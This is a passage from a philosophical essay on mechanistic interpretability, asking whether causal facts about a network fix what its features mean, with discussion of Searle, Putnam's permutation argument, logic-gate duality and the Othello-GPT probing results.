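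The two speakers, John and Steve, point out that a network might have a genuine horse feature that is sometimes wrong. A researcher checking it against the inputs would see what looks like a feature with several meanings, and the label would get a low score because of the network's mistakes. A reader of the dialogue comments that the network may have a detector that isn't fooled but that the SAE has captured badly.

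Another reader suggests looking at what the observer predicts next. Someone who sees the animal in the dark might expect a torch to reveal either brown fur or black and white spots, with equal probability. Then "horse or cow at night" accurately describes the state. If they confidently expect a horse, they were wrong. This improves on correlation, because what triggers a state can differ from what the system does with it. We could test a language model the same way, by checking whether the state leads it to predict mentions of saddles or of milking. But the test requires us to know what the predictions are about, and Steve doubts that a language model's predictions are about animals at all. A model that writes "the earth is flat" is wrong by our standards, but it is right by the standard of text prediction if the text continues that way. Steve looks for the missing standard of correctness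 in teleosemantics, where a state's meaning depends on how it came about as well as on what it does now.

### Knowing a rule without stating it

Martin Davies, a philosopher who wrote about neural networks in 1990, was interested in whole rules more than in single states. He wanted to know when a system has tacit knowledge of a rule, meaning that the rule guides its behaviour although it is not written down anywhere inside. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, sets out his three conditions:

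1. Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs have meanings.
2. Causal systematicity: when several steps from input to output share a pattern in meaning, a single mechanism is responsible for all of them.
3. Syntactic structure: the inputs that fit the pattern share a physical property, and this property engages the mechanism.

Budding gives the example of a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". Two of the sentences begin "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to". A network that has memorised each sentence separately can give the same answers as one with a single mechanism for the Eiffel Tower, but the two networks respond differently to interventions. Changing the shared mechanism affects every sentence about the tower, while changing a memorised entry affects only one.

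Davies thought neural networks would fail the third condition, because they represent the same word differently in different contexts. The activity pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee", so he saw no common property that could engage a common mechanism. Budding agrees that the patterns differ but proposes a weaker condition. Language models place inputs with similar meanings close together in activation space, and this may be enough to send them through the same processing.

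But closeness alone doesn't sort inputs into kinds, since we can get from any point to any other in small steps. Some mechanism has to draw a boundary. The stricter condition may also be easier to meet than either philosopher suggests. Suppose "coffee" produces the activations $(3, 1)$ in one phrase and $(3, -2)$ in the other. The patterns differ, but both extend 3 units along the first axis, and a mechanism that reads only this direction will treat them exactly alike. Two patterns can differ as wholes and still have a property in common. Whether language models have such directions for the relevant meanings is an empirical question. (Budding credits the sorting to the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. In a transformer, this layer gives a token the same word vector in every sentence, so any sorting of whole sentences by meaning has to happen in later layers.)

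Budding's evidence for causal systematicity comes from Meng and colleagues, who edited facts in the language model GPT-J in 2022. To locate a fact, they corrupted the model's activations until it stopped giving the right answer, then restored them piece by piece to see which ones made it answer correctly again. This pointed to certain components in the middle layers. They then changed the weights there so that the model would associate the Eiffel Tower with a different city. The edited model also gave the new answer to paraphrased prompts, while most unrelated answers stayed the same. In an example Budding describes, a model edited to place the tower in Berlin wrote that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way there.

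Budding calls this evidence compelling but preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over to paraphrases, and some changed unrelated answers. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits in other places worked about as well as edits where the fact was thought to be stored. A successful edit may therefore override a fact rather than rewrite it where the model stores it. The edit also acts at the last token of the name "Eiffel Tower", so the sentences it affects share that name as well as a topic. A question that described the tower without naming it would be a harder test of whether the mechanism responds to meaning.

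A network could meet all three of Davies's conditions without having the concepts in the rule. Most people follow rules of grammar that they couldn't state, because they lack the concepts a linguist would use. Gareth Evans's generality constraint also separates following a rule from having its concepts, since tacit knowledge of grammar is useful for little besides forming sentences, while people can use a belief for many purposes. Budding acknowledges that the shared mechanism doesn't need a meaning of its own either. The conditions could therefore support the claim that a network tacitly knows where the Eiffel Tower is without supporting a label such as "Eiffel Tower" for any state inside it.

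### Tests for concepts

*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) tests for concepts more directly. It starts from Jerry Fodor's requirements for concepts: they are causes and effects in the mind, apply to things in the world, combine into thoughts and larger concepts, are often learned, and are the same in different people.

The researchers tested five image networks, three of them pretrained, on pictures of simple shapes in 18 classes with invented names such as "dax" and "blick". Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and either a clean or a fuzzy outline. A dax, for example, had ovals in a horizontal row with clean outlines. They trained linear classifiers on each network's final activations, some to identify the class and others to detect a single attribute. They could also remove an attribute from the activations by deleting the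 direction that best separated its values.

| Test | What a network must do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Give the right name when only one attribute of a picture changes | About 98% correct |
| Token of a type | Represent "vertical" so that a detector trained on some classes works on others | About 75% on new classes after training on few classes, higher after training on many |
| Modular | Keep shape and outline detectable after someone removes layout | Largely passed, less reliably after training on few classes |
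| Causal | Lose the ability to tell apart names that differ only in layout after someone removes layout | All five networks failed |

The failure of the causal test makes the other results less impressive. The grounded test measures only the names the network outputs. Lovering and Pavlick point out that it is evidence about *internal* concepts only if these concepts also cause the names, which the causal test was supposed to establish. A network could also pass the modular test while failing the causal one. Suppose it stores the layout twice, in two neurons, and the detector reads the first while the naming classifier reads the second. Removing the first neuron would disable the detector but leave the names unchanged.

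Lovering and Pavlick think the networks may represent "horizontal oval" as a unit, in addition to "horizontal" and "oval", and that the naming classifier may read only the combined unit. Alternatively, the method of removal may have been too weak, since it deleted one direction at a time and removed only linearly encoded information. Deleting more directions damaged all the attributes.

They also looked at earlier layers for signs that the networks build a class from its attributes. Classes became recognisable only after their attributes did, and at about the expected rate. But if a network builds "dax" from "oval", it should get the name wrong on the same pictures where it gets the shape wrong. In most of the networks, the mistakes on individual pictures hardly matched until the final layer. This is inconclusive too, because two classifiers that are both guessing will also make different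 mistakes.

The causal test has another weakness for the pretrained networks. The researchers left these networks unchanged and trained the naming classifier themselves, so the networks never used any of their states to name a dax. Interventions on language models are better in this respect because they can change the model's own answers, as happened when Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China".

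The researchers also set the right names, since they had defined what a dax is. When they showed 150 people three examples of each class and asked them to name new pictures, the majority's choice agreed with the official name only 63% of the time. People often failed to see whether an outline was clean or fuzzy. Lovering and Pavlick reply, correctly, that someone can mistake a cat for a skunk and still have the concept of a cat. But this means the standard of correctness in these tests comes from the definition, not from the people or the networks.

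Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz propose a weaker criterion in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). They treat understanding as seeing connections. In their view, a model has conceptual understanding of something when it forms a feature that connects the diverse manifestations of that thing. More demanding kinds of understanding involve linking features through facts about the world, or finding a principle that replaces a collection of memorised facts. They don't claim that any of this makes a model's understanding like a person's.

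To say which inputs a feature should connect, we already have to know what the feature is about. The Golden Gate Bridge feature seems to implement a concept because it responds to the bridge in several languages and in pictures, and this is a reasonable description of what is impressive about it. But a Greek sentence and a photograph count as examples of one thing only because both are of the bridge. A feature from a random network also connected different texts, firing on "Stark" in both Starkville and Tony Stark. We don't credit that network with a concept because we know that the town and the superhero have nothing in common here except a string of letters.

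### Can role be enough?

Each of these accounts starts from something whose meaning is already given. Geiger and colleagues and Davies start from meaningful inputs and outputs, Harding and Yetman from a property to look for, Lovering and Pavlick from definitions, and Beckmann and Queloz from a set of manifestations. Conceptual role semantics is more ambitious and, in its purest form, holds that a state's meaning is just its role in thinking: what leads to it, what it combines with and what follows from it.

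This works best for logical concepts. If someone infers "P and Q" from the two separate claims, and each claim from "P and Q", there seems to be nothing more to find out about what they mean by "and". It also works well for the concept of Santa Claus, a problem case in the dialogue on misrepresentation. Santa doesn't exist, so no state can carry information about him, but the concept has a rich role involving presents, reindeer and December.

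Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied the view to language models in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022). They argue that these models probably capture important aspects of meaning, and that we can find out what a model means only by examining how its internal states relate to one another, not from its architecture, training data or training objective. If they are right, interpretability research is the main way to study meaning in language models.

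However, the view has difficulty explaining error. The network that treats a smirk and a grin as a match does so because of the role its state actually has. If that role fixes the meaning, the state means "match, or smirk and grin", and the network is not mistaken. To avoid this, we have to base the meaning on an idealised role, and then we must again choose between the two circuits.

If every causal connection contributes to a state's meaning, a little more training will change the meaning of many states, and two networks trained from different random seeds may have no concepts in common. Fodor's requirement that concepts be the same in different people would fail for the same reason. We could count only the important connections, but then we would need a way to tell which ones those are.

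The XNOR circuit raises a more basic problem. Swapping $A_1$ with $A_3$, $A_2$ with $A_4$, and $B_1$ with $B_2$ leaves the wiring unchanged, so $B_1$ and $B_2$ have the same kind of role in the circuit. If role alone determined meaning, they would mean the same thing, but one is about shapes and the other about faces. A defender can reply that the circuit is tiny, and that a child or a large network would process shapes differently from faces, which would give the two states different roles. But this would not yet explain why one of those roles makes a state be about faces.

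Geiger and colleagues mention, without endorsing, the idea that a state's role may be all there is to its content, and cite Ned Block's "Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology" (1986). But Block's theory has two parts. One covers the state's role inside the head, which accounts for how it figures in a person's reasoning, and the other covers its relations to things in the world, which determine what it refers to.

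## Why might syntax fail to determine meaning?

Block's theory includes relations to the world because a state's role inside the head leaves open what the state refers to. Many philosophers think this is true of every internal role, no matter how complicated. If researchers have labelled a feature X, the objection to their label runs as follows:

1. A causal account describes the feature by what activates it, what it affects, and how both would change under intervention.
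2. These facts concern the form, causes and effects of the network's states, and not what any of the states is about.
3. For every assignment of contents on which the feature means X, another assignment gives it a different content and fits the same facts equally well.
4. If two assignments fit a set of facts equally well, those facts do not determine which one is correct.
5. So the causal facts do not determine that the feature means X.

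The third premise is trivially true if nothing constrains the contents. We could write "cherry" next to any state of a network, and the network would run as before. But nobody assigns contents that freely. We might require, for example, that most of a system's states be true, or that its conclusions follow from its premises. The objection is interesting only if rival assignments can meet requirements like these.

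### No meaning, several meanings, or no fact

John Searle made the best-known argument of this kind in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by their shapes and follows the rules to pass other characters back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of them. Searle thought a computer running the same rules would understand no more than the man does. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, quotes his conclusion that "no program, by itself, is sufficient for intentionality". Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something.

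Searle's claim that syntax is not sufficient for meaning is easy to confuse with two others, that syntax underdetermines meaning and that meaning is indeterminate. Suppose an eavesdropper intercepts six letters that one key decodes as ATTACK and another as RETIRE. If a monkey typed the letters, they have no meaning, although they look just like a message, and this is the possibility Searle had in mind. If a general sent them, they do have a meaning, but the letters alone underdetermine it, because they are compatible with both messages and only the general's choice of key settles which one he sent. If he chose the letters so that both keys would work, and favoured neither, the meaning is indeterminate, because there is no fact about which message he sent.

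Even if Searle is wrong about programs, underdetermination could remain a problem, because every system with the right program might mean something without the program determining what it means. Underdetermination by the causal facts inside a network also doesn't imply indeterminacy, since facts about the network's training or surroundings might settle what its features mean. The numbered argument supports only underdetermination, but that is enough to put a feature's label in doubt, because a researcher who calls something a deception feature needs it to mean deception in particular.

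Searle later stated as an axiom that syntax by itself neither constitutes meaning nor suffices for it. Søgaard regards this as an empirical claim that could turn out to be false of language models. Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, goes further and treats the abilities of neural networks as evidence against Searle. But Searle assumed from the start that the room's answers were perfect, so better answers from real machines don't affect his argument.

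### Newman's objection and Putnam's permutations

Two older arguments, neither of them about computers, show how rival assignments can survive reasonable requirements. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell held that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that this would be almost no knowledge at all. Take a set $D$ whose members stand in a relation $R$, and any other set $A$ with the same number of members. Pair them off with a one-to-one function $f$ from $D$ to $A$, and define

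$$R' = \{(f(x), f(y)) : (x, y) \in R\}$$

Then $A$ with the relation $R'$ has the same structure as $D$ with $R$. So, as Russell conceded, if we say only that some things stand in *some* relation with a certain structure, we have said nothing about them except how many there are.

A similar problem arises for the loop of weekday activations in Llama 3.1 8B. The loop has the same structure as the days of the week, with each day next to the one before and the one after, but this doesn't establish that it represents them. Snow White's seven dwarfs have the same structure, if we write their names around a circle and call two dwarfs neighbours when their names are adjacent. We can exclude the dwarfs by requiring the relation to be "comes a day later", but then we are stipulating what the loop is about rather than deriving it from the structure.

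Hilary Putnam published a related argument in 1980 and 1981. It deals with the requirement that an assignment of contents should make the right sentences true. Let $I$ be an interpretation that assigns an object in a domain $D$ to each name $c$, and a set of objects or ordered lists of objects to each predicate $P$. Let $\varphi$ be a permutation of $D$, a function that sends each object to exactly one object and leaves none out. Now define a second interpretation $J$:

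$$J(c) = \varphi(I(c)), \qquad J(P) = \{(\varphi(d_1), \ldots, \varphi(d_n)) : (d_1, \ldots, d_n) \in I(P)\}$$

Every sentence has the same truth value under $J$ as under $I$. A simple sentence $P(c_1, \ldots, c_n)$ is true under $J$ exactly when the objects $\varphi(I(c_1)), \ldots, \varphi(I(c_n))$ are, in that order, in $J(P)$. Since $\varphi$ sends different objects to different objects, this happens exactly when $I(c_1), \ldots, I(c_n)$ are in $I(P)$, which is when the sentence is true under $I$. The truth value of a sentence built with "not" or "and" depends only on the truth values of its parts, so these sentences also have the same truth value under both. If some object $d$ makes "something is sticky" true under $I$, then $\varphi(d)$ makes it true under $J$, and because every object is $\varphi(d)$ for some $d$, the converse holds too.

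Three objects are enough to see it work. Let the domain contain a spider, a fly and a web, and let $\varphi$ send the spider to the fly, the fly to the web, and the web to the spider:

| Expression | Under $I$ | Under $J$ |
|---|---|---|
| "Spider" | the spider | the fly |
| "Fly" | the fly | the web |
| "Web" | the web | the spider |
| "is sticky" | true of the web | true of the spider |
| "eats" | holds from the spider to the fly | holds from the fly to the web |

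"Spider eats Fly" is true under $I$ because the spider eats the fly. Under $J$, "Spider" refers to the fly, "Fly" refers to the web, and "eats" stands for a relation that the fly bears to the web, so the sentence is true again. "Fly eats Spider" is false under both interpretations. Choosing the interpretation that makes the most sentences true therefore wouldn't decide between $I$ and $J$.

Putnam redefined "cat" and "mat" in the sentence "A cat is on a mat" so that they refer to cherries and trees in the actual world. What they refer to varies between possible worlds, so that the sentence has the same truth value in each world as it had before. Considering what would have been true in other circumstances therefore doesn't settle what the words refer to. Looking at reasoning doesn't settle it either, because any form of inference that preserves truth under $I$ also preserves it under $J$.

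If a network's states work like sentences, we can permute their contents in the same way, and the network will be right and wrong on the same occasions as before. Features may not combine like the words in a sentence, in which case the theorem doesn't strictly apply. But this doesn't help much in defending a label, because states with less structure put fewer constraints on their contents. The last row of the table provides a better objection. Flies don't eat webs, and $J$ works only because Putnam lets "eats" stand for any set of pairs.

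### Relabelling the XNOR circuit

The circuit for Premack's task, which compares two shapes, compares two faces and then compares the results, has rival readings that are not contrived at all. We have read a 1 on $A_3$ or $A_4$ as a smile and a 0 as a frown. If we read them the other way round, nothing in the circuit changes, because

$$\mathrm{XNOR}(1 - A_3,\, 1 - A_4) = \mathrm{XNOR}(A_3, A_4)$$

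$B_2$ is still 1 when the faces match, and $C$ still gives the right answer. The circuit therefore doesn't determine whether a 1 on $A_3$ means the face is smiling or frowning, though $B_2$ means "the faces match" either way.

If we read the inputs as arrows pointing up or down instead of as faces, the content of $B_2$ changes, and it means that the arrows point the same way. Nothing in the circuit determines whether its inputs represent arrows or faces, so Geiger and colleagues need their assumption that the inputs already have contents.

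Suppose we grant that assumption and fix the contents of the inputs and the output. We can still try swapping "same" and "different" on both $B_1$ and $B_2$:

| $B_1, B_2$ | Usual reading | Swapped reading | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | both pairs same | both pairs different | yes |
| 1, 0 | first same, second different | first different, second same | no |
| 0, 1 | first different, second same | first same, second different | no |
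| 0, 0 | both pairs different | both pairs same | yes |

$C$ indicates whether the two relations are the same, and on either reading its value follows from those of $B_1$ and $B_2$. Swapping the labels on $B_2$ alone would not work, because in the top row the first pair would then be "same" and the second "different", yet $C$ would indicate that the relations agree. The effects of $B_2$ therefore fit both readings, but its connection with the inputs distinguishes them. $B_2$ is 1 when the faces match, so the swapped reading would be false every time.

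Good performance doesn't show which reading is correct, because on the swapped reading the circuit still reaches a true answer, but from two falsehoods. Steering experiments would also have trouble excluding the swap, because they mainly test a feature's effects. Examples of the inputs that activate a feature can exclude it if we know what the inputs are about and accept that a state shouldn't be false every time it occurs. Hardly anyone would reject that principle, but it is about meaning and isn't part of the definition of causal abstraction.

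### One gate, two functions

Philosophers of computation have found a similar problem before any content about the world comes in. Fresco (2021), in *Long-arm functional individuation of computation*, describes an electrical gate that distinguishes low voltages (1 to 3 volts) from high ones (4 to 6 volts). Its output is high only if both of its inputs are. Whether it is an AND gate depends on which voltage stands for "true":

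| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high is true | If low is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | F, F gives F | T, T gives T |
| low | high | low | F, T gives F | T, F gives T |
| high | low | low | T, F gives F | F, T gives T |
| high | high | high | T, T gives T | F, F gives F |

The fourth column is the truth table for "and", and the fifth is the one for "or". Logicians call such pairs of functions duals. The dual of XNOR is XOR, so we could redescribe every gate in Premack's circuit as an XOR gate by exchanging 0 and 1 everywhere.

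In *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, Copeland and Shagrir (2026) describe a system as computationally indeterminate when it potentially computes several functions and there is no fact about which it actually computes. The gate example shows only that the gate alone doesn't determine which function it computes, and something outside the gate might determine that.

In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir tries to show that syntax fails to determine meaning, using the example of a gate that connects two pressure sensors to a robot arm. The gate gives a high output if at least one input is high. In one scenario, a high voltage stands for contact on one side of the arm's grasping surface, and the arm moves if there is contact on either side. We would explain this by saying that the gate computes "or". In the other scenario, a *low* voltage stands for contact. The output is low only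 if there is contact on both sides, so we would say that the gate computes "and". The gate is physically the same in both scenarios, so Shagrir concludes that what the voltages represent determines which function it computes.

Shagrir was writing about a book by Frances Egan, who thinks that computations are real but that the contents we ascribe to them are only a gloss. In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan answers that the scenarios differ causally, in how voltages and sensors affect the arm, not in what represents what. She argues that once we have specified how the gate behaves at each voltage, we have fully specified its computation.

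Egan is right that we can describe both arms without using the word "represents". In the first scenario contact produces a high voltage, and in the second it produces a low one. But a full list of the gate's responses to voltages fits "and" and "or" equally well. If computing a function is more than responding to voltages, the list leaves open which function the gate computes. Some philosophers deny that it is anything more, but Shagrir points out that this position would be awkward for Egan, because the mathematical function is central to her account.

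The wider dispute is whether content helps determine which computation a system performs. Shagrir and Mark Sprevak say it does, and Michael Rescorla agrees at least for many explanations in cognitive science. Chalmers, Egan and Gualtiero Piccinini say it doesn't. Piccinini's *Computation without Representation* (2008) classifies computational states by their functions in a mechanism, which he thinks we can specify without mentioning content.

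Defining computation without appealing to content creates other problems. Fresco discusses Joe Dewhurst's proposal to classify computations by physical properties alone. The gate then computes neither "and" nor "or", so the original problem disappears. But the proposal also implies that two gates made to the same blueprint perform different computations if their voltage ranges differ slightly. Dimitri Coelho Mollo avoids this by ignoring any physical difference that doesn't affect how the device works, so a gate running on water pressure can perform the same computation as an electrical one. On his view, though, the logical function still isn't part of the computation. Fresco objects that this separates computation from the explanations scientists give, such as the claim that a neuron in the locust's visual system multiplies two quantities to time the locust's escape. Fresco would settle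 such cases by looking at how the system interacts with its environment, still without appealing to content.

According to Fresco, Shagrir accepts that a physical system can implement an automaton without representing anything. Shagrir's argument in *In defense of the semantic view of computation* (2020) starts from the fact that some systems implement several automata at once, even in the same physical properties. He brings in content only afterwards, to determine which automaton the system computes. In *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022), he adds that a computing system must preserve certain relations among the things it represents. Chalmers could agree with Shagrir about what implementation is and still deny that computation requires anything more.

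Shagrir also distinguishes the choice of labels for a gate's states from the choice of the states themselves. Suppose a gate's inputs and output can each be at a low, middle or high voltage. The output is low if both inputs are low, high if both are high, and middle otherwise. If we count low and middle as "false" and high as "true", the gate computes "and". If we count only low as "false", it computes "or". The change from "and" to "or" comes from moving the line between the two states, not from relabelling them. This is the first of the two difficulties for feature labels, in which the vehicles themselves are unsettled. A researcher who chooses a threshold above which a feature counts as active may run into it.

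The choice between AND and OR matters little to someone defending a feature's label. If a high voltage means contact, then "high when both sides have contact" and "low when at least one side lacks contact" describe the same gate in the same situations. But we can't tell from the gate whether a high voltage means contact. Neither side of the dispute offers a way to infer content from computation. If content helps to determine the computation, we need to know the content before we can say which computation the network performs, and if it doesn't, the network performs the same computation whatever its states mean.

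### Are the outputs of language models meaningless?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, apply these arguments to language models. They claim that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produced them had certain intentions, and that language models can't have those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge that she said something false. On their view, what "bat" meant depended on her intention, even though her listeners had a better interpretation available. They argue more generally that the marks in English sentences could belong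 to infinitely many possible languages, and that a speaker's attitudes are needed to connect them with one of these languages. These attitudes needn't be conscious. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and what she means depends on which concept led her to speak.

They give several reasons why a language model can't do the same. Its tokens are pieces of text chosen for efficiency, so they often don't match units of meaning. "Bat" gets the same vector whether it means the animal or the club used in baseball. A network of the same design could equally process proteins or brain scans, since nothing in its vectors marks them as standing for words.

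The point about vectors holds only for the embedding layer, since later layers represent a word differently in different contexts. Researchers could look in those later layers for two states for "bat", and test by intervention whether one makes the model write about wings and the other about cricket. If they found such states, the model, much like Sita, would have two internal states for one word, either of which can explain why it used the word.

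Hattiangadi and Schoubye would presumably reply that these states still don't mean anything. But it is unclear what Sita's concepts have that such states would lack. On their account, implicit beliefs consist of internal units that correspond to things in some domain and whose properties systematically correlate with the properties of those things. If this is enough, whether language models have implicit beliefs is an empirical question, and we can't answer it by looking at how their tokens are chosen. If it is not enough, perhaps because of Newman's objection, Sita's concepts also need something else, and we would have to know what it is before we could say that a model lacks it.

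Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reply to conceptual role semantics is stronger, and it addresses the view's best case, a model that always follows the rules of inference for "and". They point out that an AND gate follows the same pattern, and that its two values can stand for on and off, bright and dim, or any other pair of states. The pattern amounts to *conjunction* only if the items it connects can be true or false. So even the meaning of "and" depends on whether other states already have meanings.

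They also imagine a language called English\*, which has the same syntax as English but a very different interpretation. If a model's training text had come from speakers of English\* but had all the same statistical properties, the model would have ended up with the same weights and produced the same outputs. They use the example to argue that models respond only to statistical stand-ins for meaning. It also illustrates the third premise of the objection, since the same network, with the same features, fits both languages.

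Putnam's theorem implies that there is a language, English\*, that reinterprets the words of English but in which exactly the same sentences are true. It doesn't imply that any community would speak it. What people write depends partly on what they see, want and need to tell each other. If "cat" meant cherry, recipes and letters to the vet would look very different, unless the meanings of thousands of other words had shifted to compensate. English\* is therefore possible in the sense that the text doesn't rule it out, but this is a weaker claim than it may seem when we imagine two communities that happen to produce the same text.

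Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare chatbot answers to an ant's trail that happens to look like a sentence. A reader who understands the "sentence" is in effect pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this apparent meaning ersatz meaning, and think it can still be useful, because treating a model's output as English often leads us to true beliefs. Feature labels might be useful in the same way. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" helps people predict what a steered model will write, and it could do so even if the feature had no meaning except the one its interpreters give it.

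### Does syntax already contain some meaning?

Havlík rejects the premise of all these arguments, that syntax can exist without meaning. To apply a rule about dots and dashes in Morse code, a person must be able to tell a dot from a dash and recognise three dots as the same sequence each time. Havlík calls this the *minimal semantic content* of the symbols and argues that a symbol has to refer to itself before it can refer to anything else. He also quotes Searle's 2002 remark that "the syntactical interpretation requires a semantics", which seems to undermine the sharp division between syntax and semantics on which the Chinese room argument depends.

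A thing can be distinguishable without being about anything. A lock distinguishes its key from all other keys, yet neither the lock nor the key is about anything. Even if three dots refer to themselves, that doesn't tell us that they stand for the letter S in Morse code, since a different code could have assigned them to another letter. Havlík himself says that more complex references depend on context. Minimal content of this kind would make every feature meaningful only in the sense that it refers to itself.

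Searle's remark weakens Searle's own position more than it weakens the objection about features. If nothing counts as a symbol until somebody gives it a meaning, he can't describe a computer as having only syntax. But a causal account of a network can start from activations and their effects rather than from symbols, and none of the four premises about features refers to symbols.

### How many readings survive a rich structure?

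A more promising reply is that rival readings are plentiful only because the examples are so small. We can check this by counting the readings of the XNOR circuit. Its seven variables have two values each, so there are $2^7 = 128$ ways to choose which variables to read in reverse. An XNOR gate remains an XNOR gate exactly when we reverse an even number of the three variables it connects. We can reverse any of the four inputs, but each gate then determines whether we must also reverse its output. The structure therefore rules out 112 readings and leaves $2^4 = 16$. Swapping smiles and frowns is one of the 16, but swapping "same" and "different" on $B_1$ and $B_2$ alone is not.

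Adding more XNOR gates wouldn't reduce the number of readings, because each gate adds a new variable along with its constraint. Adding a different kind of gate helps more. If we add an AND gate that takes $B_1$ and $B_2$ as inputs, only four readings remain, as long as we insist that it is an AND gate and not an OR gate.

The weekday loop is another example. There are 5,040 ways to assign the seven days to its seven positions, but only 14 keep neighbouring days together. Two of these remain if the model also treats Saturday and Sunday differently from the other days, and only one remains if it also distinguishes the day before from the day after. A large language model has far more relations among its states, so it may well have no symmetries.

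Søgaard cites evidence from real models. Without a dictionary, researchers can match vectors for English words to vectors for German words by looking for the pairing that best preserves the distances between words. An equilateral triangle matches its copy in six ways, but a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 matches its copy in only one. In practice, this method has worked well enough to extract bilingual dictionaries, and researchers have found similar correspondences between language models and models of images. Søgaard argues that these results would have been impossible if language models had learned only how expressions relate to one another.

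The success of this method suggests that the structure has few symmetries. But Søgaard's conclusion doesn't seem to follow, since two networks that had learned only how expressions relate to one another could still match if English and German speakers use their words in similar patterns. Matching one set of vectors to another also doesn't connect either set to the world. Søgaard partly accepts this. He distinguishes weak reference, which relates a model's states to some other representation of the world, from strong reference, which relates them to the world itself, and his evidence is for weak reference.

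Newman's objection applies however rich the structure is. The one surviving assignment of days to the loop is unique only if we already assume that the loop is about days and that its order stands for their order in time. We can also match the dwarfs to the enriched loop by choosing suitable relations among them. Rich structure can therefore rule out rival assignments within a given domain, but it can't determine the domain unless something restricts which relations count.

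### Natural referents

David Lewis proposed a restriction of this sort in 1984. In Putnam's argument, every set of things is an equally good candidate for what a word refers to. Lewis thought that some sets are more natural than others because their members really resemble one another. An interpretation is better if it both fits what speakers say and assigns natural referents. The relation between a spider and the fly it eats is more natural than the one that $J$ assigns to "eats", so $I$ is the better interpretation even though both make the same sentences true. Similarly, coming a day later is a more natural relation than having adjacent names on a diagram of the dwarfs.

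Putnam had already answered proposals like this by arguing that "Words refer to natural things" is just one more sentence, so we can permute the reference of "natural" along with that of every other word. Lewis replied that this misunderstands the proposal, which requires that the referents actually *be* natural, rather than that the sentence be true under some interpretation. This seems right, because otherwise no account of reference could work, even one that nobody had stated.

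It is harder to say what makes something natural. Lewis suggested that the most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, and that other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in those terms. Spiders and eating would both require extremely long definitions, and nobody knows whether their rivals' definitions would be longer or shorter. Still, we don't need an exact measure to reject the assignment in the right-hand column of the table.

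Naturalness may also help explain how a network can make mistakes. The network that treats a smirk and a grin as a match has a state that we can describe either as "the faces match" or as "the faces match, or one smirks and the other grins". The first description is clearly more natural. If Lewis is right, that is a reason to think it gives the state's meaning, and isn't just more convenient for making predictions. The network would then really be wrong about the smirk and the grin.

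But most of the rival readings that trouble interpretability researchers aren't strange enough for naturalness to exclude them. Smiling is no more natural than frowning, and faces are no more natural than arrows. A feature could plausibly be about a fault in a program or an upcoming error message, and about a spider or the word "spider". Preferring natural referents could even mislead researchers. A network may sort its inputs into classes that no short description captures, and researchers who favour natural referents would then give one of its states a tidy label that doesn't match what the network uses the state for.

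## How are rival labels for the same feature told apart?

A researcher who has just labelled a feature usually worries about a second ordinary label that fits the examples equally well, rather than the contrived reinterpretations used in permutation arguments. Suppose a feature fires on every text about coffee in a sample and on nothing else. The label "coffee" fits these data, but so does "words that begin with c-o-f-f" if no text in the sample mentions a coffin. Collecting more texts of the same kind won't help, so the researcher has to find a case for which the two labels predict different things.

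### Black and white, or mine and yours

The best-studied case is Othello, a game in which two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million random games, written as lists of squares, to continue a game with a legal move. The network, Othello-GPT, was never shown a board or given the rules. Its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It did almost as well when the researchers left out all training games that began with one particular opening move, of the four possible, so it can't simply have memorised games.

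To test whether the network tracks the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer, not much better than on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the network's best layer, compared with about 25% on the random network. They concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

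Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network and changed the labels. They called a disc "mine" if it had the colour of the player about to move, and "yours" if it had the other colour. Their best results at any layer were:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
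| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

On any single turn, the two sets of labels sort the discs in the same way. Let $s$ be 1 for a black disc and $-1$ for a white one, let $m$ be 1 if black is about to move and $-1$ if white is, and let $r$ be 1 for "mine" and $-1$ for "yours". Then

$$r = s \cdot m$$

On black's turns $m = 1$, so $r = s$ for every disc, and a probe trained only on those turns would score the same with either set of labels. On white's turns $r = -s$, so every black disc is labeled "yours". Telling the two sets of labels apart therefore requires positions from both players' turns.

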